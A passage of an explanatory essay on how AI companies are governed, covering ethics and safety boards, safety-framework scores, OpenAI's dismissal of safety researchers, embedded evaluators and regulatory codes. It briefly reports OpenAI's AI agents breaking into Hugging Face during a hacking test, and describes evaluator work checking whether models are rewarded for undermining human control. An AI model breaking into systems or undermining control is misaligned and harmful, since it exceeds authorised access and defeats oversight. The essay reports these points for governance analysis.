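A takeover, Fama and Jensen's remedy for a failed board, is unlikely to remove a chief executive whom these bodies had failed to dismiss. Someone who bought all of Anthropic's Class A shares would still have only 49.9 per cent of the ordinary votes and could not elect the trust's directors. These limits also protect Anthropic from a buyer who would be worse than its present managers. Gadinis gives the example of Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors had a duty to accept it even if they thought him the wrong owner.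 The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American AI developers have no trust or foundation that chooses their directors. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions that Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta. Those votes give him a majority. Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in his hands, according to Reuters.

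| AI developer | Who runs it | Who can dismiss him | Who can replace those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Alphabet's management, under Sundar Pichai | Alphabet's board, which answers to shareholders; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have most of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's board | Zuckerberg |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | SpaceX's board | Musk |

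Hassabis is the only one of the three who reports to another executive. Pichai could dismiss him as he could the head of any other division, without needing the support of a trust or a group of founders. But Pichai has to keep Google's products competitive, and nobody outside the company could make him act if Hassabis took dangerous risks that were good for business.

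## How to design a safety or ethics board at an AI company

Google, Meta and other technology companies have tried to give outsiders a say in ethical questions without letting them dismiss the chief executive. They usually set up an ethics board, whose members, mostly outsiders, advise the company or, less often, decide some questions themselves. The members of a safety committee, by contrast, are directors, so they can also vote on whether to dismiss the chief executive.

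### Earlier ethics boards

Google announced an advisory council on advanced technology in March 2019. Its eight members were supposed to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Thousands of Google employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member publicly withdrew. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met. The episode shows that choosing members badly can end a board, but not whether this one would have been useful.

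Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted about three years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 most of the board opposed even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced without consulting the board that it would develop such drones for schools, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project within days, so the public protest may have achieved what the board's advice had not, though members can resign only once. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that Axon replaced the board with a council that comments on a limited number of products.

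DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, but Google never publicly named the board's members. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that, after years of talks, Google had rejected DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. DeepMind had an internal review committee, which played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

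Meta's Oversight Board has more power than any of these. It can overrule Meta's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta can decline its broader recommendations, and the board has no say over who runs the company. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board criticised Meta that April for making the changes hastily, but could not reverse them.

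### What the board should do

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. They focus on boards that could prevent serious harm to many people, and think no single design suits every company.

A safety board could advise the directors on research priorities, partnerships and new investors. These decisions shape a company for years, but the advice achieves little if the directors care mostly about profit. The board could also review each new model before its release. This gives it a definite moment to intervene, but its members need enough expertise and time to judge the model.

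The board could also help to assess particular risks, or pay outsiders to do so. The danger is that the company's own staff will check less carefully because they expect the board to catch their mistakes. Suppose the staff catch a share $t$ of dangerous flaws and the board catches half of the rest. Together they catch

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2}.$$

If the staff catch 90 per cent of problems and the board catches half of the rest, the total is 95 per cent. If the staff relax and catch only 80 per cent, the total falls to 90 per cent, which is what the staff would have caught without a board.

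An ethics board can review how the company manages risk in general. This is most useful where there are no internal auditors, but few people who join ethics boards know how to do it. The board can also interpret the company's published principles, though this matters only if managers take them seriously. And it can receive complaints from whistleblowers, if staff trust it to protect them. Schuett and colleagues briefly raise the possibility of letting an ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. Of these responsibilities, only appointing directors would give the board formal influence over whether the chief executive stays.

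### Inside or outside the company

An internal board consists of employees, who know the company and can easily get information. But managers can disband it, and its members may damage their careers by opposing a release. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract that can require the company to follow its decisions. It can speak more freely and might build up expertise by serving several companies. But it takes longer to learn how a company works, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a strong constraint.

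Meta's Oversight Board is external. Meta funds a purpose trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members. The trustees formally appoint the members, but Meta appoints the trustees.

A safety committee avoids part of this trade-off. Its members have directors' rights to information, and the board can give them most of its own powers. But whoever chooses the directors also controls the committee, so it is only as independent as the board.

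### Who should sit on it

A company's directors can choose the board's first members, as Axon's did, or leave the choice to a special committee, as Meta's did. Schuett and colleagues prefer a special committee, because choosing badly can destroy a board before it starts. They think later members will be more independent if the board chooses them itself, though a self-appointing board has nobody to correct it if it goes wrong. They also want members to be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of how they voted.

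The boards studied had between 8 and 22 members. A larger board can handle more cases and have a wider range of members, while a smaller one can agree more easily. One member's conflict of interest matters more on a small board. Senior people are better at getting managers to listen, but they often leave the detailed work to others. Famous members bring good publicity, as they did at Theranos.

Time and pay are harder to get right. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 in a year with the usual two meetings. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. A member paid $15,000 can resign on principle without much hardship, but probably won't spend weeks studying a model. A member paid several hundred thousand dollars can spend that time, but has more to lose by annoying the company. Making members hard to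 remove reduces that risk, and seems better than paying them too little to do the work.

### How it should decide

Small differences in voting rules can change the result. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board with a high voting threshold or quorum may be unable to act. A board also has to be able to meet at short notice without the company's permission. Meta's board normally needs eight weeks' notice to meet in person, but two days' notice to meet remotely, and less in an emergency.

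A company can ignore even a binding decision. If it breaks its contract with an external board, the worst legal consequence is that it has to pay damages. A company that expects to earn billions from a release might decide to pay. The contract could also let the company's directors overrule the ethics board by at least as large a majority. An advisory board can put pressure on the company by publishing its opinion, or its members can threaten to resign. Both work better if many employees agree with the board and could easily find other jobs.

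### Money and facts

A company that pays for its ethics board year by year can threaten to cut the budget. Meta made this harder by paying several years in advance into the trust that funds its Oversight Board, which had a budget of $20 million a year. A board also needs staff to do research and draft reports. At Axon, an outside group called the Policing Project did this work for the ethics board.

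Information is harder for a board to get than money, because the company can withhold facts, supply them late, or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues expect managers' reports to be too positive and think whistleblowers' reports may be too negative, so they recommend comparing several sources. A board can also hire its own lawyers, auditors or researchers, though it may waste money repeating work the company has already commissioned.

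### What developers have promised in writing

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI developers published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, most of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two equally weighted criteria concern oversight: whether the board of directors has a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk, and whether some governing body outside the board also oversees decisions.

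| Developer | Board committee | Body outside the board | Oversight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scored well for its safety committee and Anthropic for its trust. A company with both would have scored 83 per cent on oversight, so the best existing practices go far beyond what most developers have promised. Oversight counts for only a twentieth of the total score. The median total was 18 per cent, and the highest totals were 34 per cent for Anthropic and 33 per cent for OpenAI.

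These scores measure what companies have written down. They may be too low for a company whose board discusses safety every month but doesn't mention this in a framework, and too high for one with an impressive committee that never refuses anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their two oversight criteria also don't cover whether anyone can dismiss the chief executive.

Some of the documents have changed. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that would review its decisions, but a revision during the study replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The scores for Anthropic refer to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Anthropic also removed its promise to pause development regardless of what competitors did, though it explained its reasons at length. It lost points in the study for having no board committee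 on risk, but it now has a safety and risk committee. Its score on that criterion would probably rise if its policy gave the committee a clear role.

### Internal auditors and staff

Internal auditors, who check whether the company follows its own procedures, can report on safety to the directors without going through the chief executive. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, including OpenAI's and Meta's, while Microsoft's scored highest, at 50 per cent.

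Auditors can easily confirm that a team ran a safety test but may not know whether the test was any good. Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. A board would also need to hear from people who understand the tests, most of whom work for the company.

Anthropic's policy was stronger on staff complaints. Employees could anonymously report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and complaints about that officer could go to the directors. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that would discourage employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Stelling and colleagues gave these arrangements 90 per cent. OpenAI's framework scored 25 per cent, partly because it mentioned a whistleblower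 policy but did not promise to protect people who used it.

Complaints about the chief executive need a route that avoids every executive who reports to him. Such a route may still fail, as Wells Fargo's ethics line did. Staff will not use it if they expect to lose their jobs for doing so.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 12 September, Altman said he would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack.

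OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They denied this and said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep the reasoning of AI models understandable to humans.

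These details come from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors, who help whistleblowers and plainly side with the researchers. They complain that OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing evidence. A company may have good reasons not to publish evidence about former employees, so the lack of published evidence does not show that the accusation was false. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting its secrets or punishing people for being too frank.

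An independent safety board could have looked at the evidence in private. A rule could also bar the company from dismissing senior safety staff until the board has heard from them. This would slow some justified dismissals, and the company might need to suspend someone's access to its systems in the meantime. But employees would have some reason to believe they could talk to the board, or to evaluators it had approved, without losing their jobs.

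### Evaluators inside the company

Outside groups were already testing AI models before Altman made his promise. METR, a nonprofit research group, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams for what it published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the group accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models. METR therefore depends on OpenAI for access, though not for income.

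On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would become "embedded assessors". Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, and can set its own priorities within that run.

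Critics said that this was much less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

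OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data just because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

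In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations but agrees that the programme does not keep Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. (Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also analysed Anthropic's prospectus.)

Both the praise and the criticism seem fair. Apollo's right to describe what it could not see is valuable, because a supervisory body that reads "OpenAI declined to confirm this" knows what to ask next. But the assessors investigate an agreed list of technical questions. If a chief executive were pressing staff to skip a safety review, as OpenAI's directors suspected in 2023, the assessors would probably hear about it only from employees, and OpenAI chooses which employees they can talk to.

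A safety committee could choose the outside evaluators itself, as audit committees choose outside auditors. It would agree on their questions and receive their reports before managers could edit them. The company could still redact the public version, but the committee would read the full reports. This would be a change, because all twelve frameworks scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

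### The EU code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Under the code, a company should make a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. It should also name the executives who manage those risks, and someone who can assure the board that the company's methods work. Companies that sign the code agree not to retaliate against staff who report concerns to the authorities. The code does not require the committee to have the power to stop a release or dismiss the chief executive.

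No company has to sign the code. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties still apply to both companies, and a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. The European Commission can fine companies that breach those duties, which gives the code more force than an ordinary voluntary promise.

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Koch, one of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI presented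 its evaluator programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz.

A company can make such promises more binding by putting them in its safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a public finding that it had broken its word might do the company more harm.

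### A release in ten days

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model in ten days, and the safety team asks for another month of tests. The model might have a flaw that would do $10 billion of damage. The extra tests would catch such a flaw 80 per cent of the time, and waiting a month would cost the company $200 million. If $q$ is the chance that the flaw exists, the tests are worth the delay when

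$$q \times 0.8 \times \$10\text{ billion} > \$200\text{ million},$$

or when $q$ is above 2.5 per cent. The safety team puts $q$ at 5 per cent, so it values the tests at $400 million. The chief executive puts it at 1 per cent and values them at $80 million. Both may be sincere.

They could also agree on the odds but count different losses. If the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, a chief executive who accepts the 5 per cent estimate but counts only the company's losses will also value the tests at $80 million. A supervisory body therefore has to know whose losses to count as well as whose estimate to believe.

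An **advisory board** that meets four times a year, like Google's planned council, has only about a one in nine chance of holding a regular meeting within the ten days. It therefore needs the right to call a meeting itself, and the safety team needs the right to contact it directly. Even if the board meets on day four, questions both sides and recommends waiting, the chief executive can still release the model.

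If the chief executive rejects an advisory board's advice to delay a release, the board can appeal to the directors, who can order the delay. If they do nothing, the advisory board's members can resign and explain why, as members of Axon's ethics board did, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. Their resignations could embarrass the company into waiting, or the company could release the model anyway and be left without an ethics board. An advisory board is most useful when the chief executive is undecided, because frank advice might change his mind and he loses nothing by asking for it.

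**A committee with a veto.** A safety committee can order the month of tests, but the result can depend on what happens when it fails to decide. Suppose the committee has five members and needs three votes for any decision. Two want to wait, two want to release, and one feels too poorly informed to vote. The model comes out on day ten if the committee has to vote to stop a release, but stays in testing if the company needs the committee's approval.

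Requiring approval also changes the chief executive's incentives. If the committee's silence counts as consent, he gains by sending test results late in the review period. Late or confusing papers only delay his own product if he needs three votes in favour. But an overworked or timid committee may also hold up safe models, so it needs enough staff to decide quickly.

The committee also needs a broad definition of "release". Otherwise the chief executive could avoid the veto by offering the model to a few hundred customers as a preview, or by using it inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a veto that covered only public releases would not have prevented it.

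**A trust that can replace directors.** In this design, a trust can freely replace four of the company's seven directors, one more than Anthropic's trust can. On day three, the trustees read the safety team's objection and ask the directors to postpone the release. The directors might agree just to keep their seats. If they refuse, the trustees can replace all four, and the new majority can order a delay without dismissing anyone else.

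The trustees could in theory replace directors in a day, if the company's rules let them act in writing. But they would need four qualified people who were ready to join a board in the middle of a dispute and judge the model within a week. Staff and investors would see the trust overturn the board to delay a release by a month. The trustees might reasonably decide to save their power for a more serious dispute, and a chief executive who expects this can ignore them on each release.

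A trust is better suited to protecting the safety committee. Suppose the committee refuses to approve the model, and the directors respond by replacing its members with people who will. The trustees would only have to recognise that the directors had removed people for doing their job, not decide whether the flaw has a 1 or a 5 per cent chance of existing. They could then replace those directors. But the new committee could approve the model within hours, so the company's rules should delay any change of members until the trustees have had time to act.
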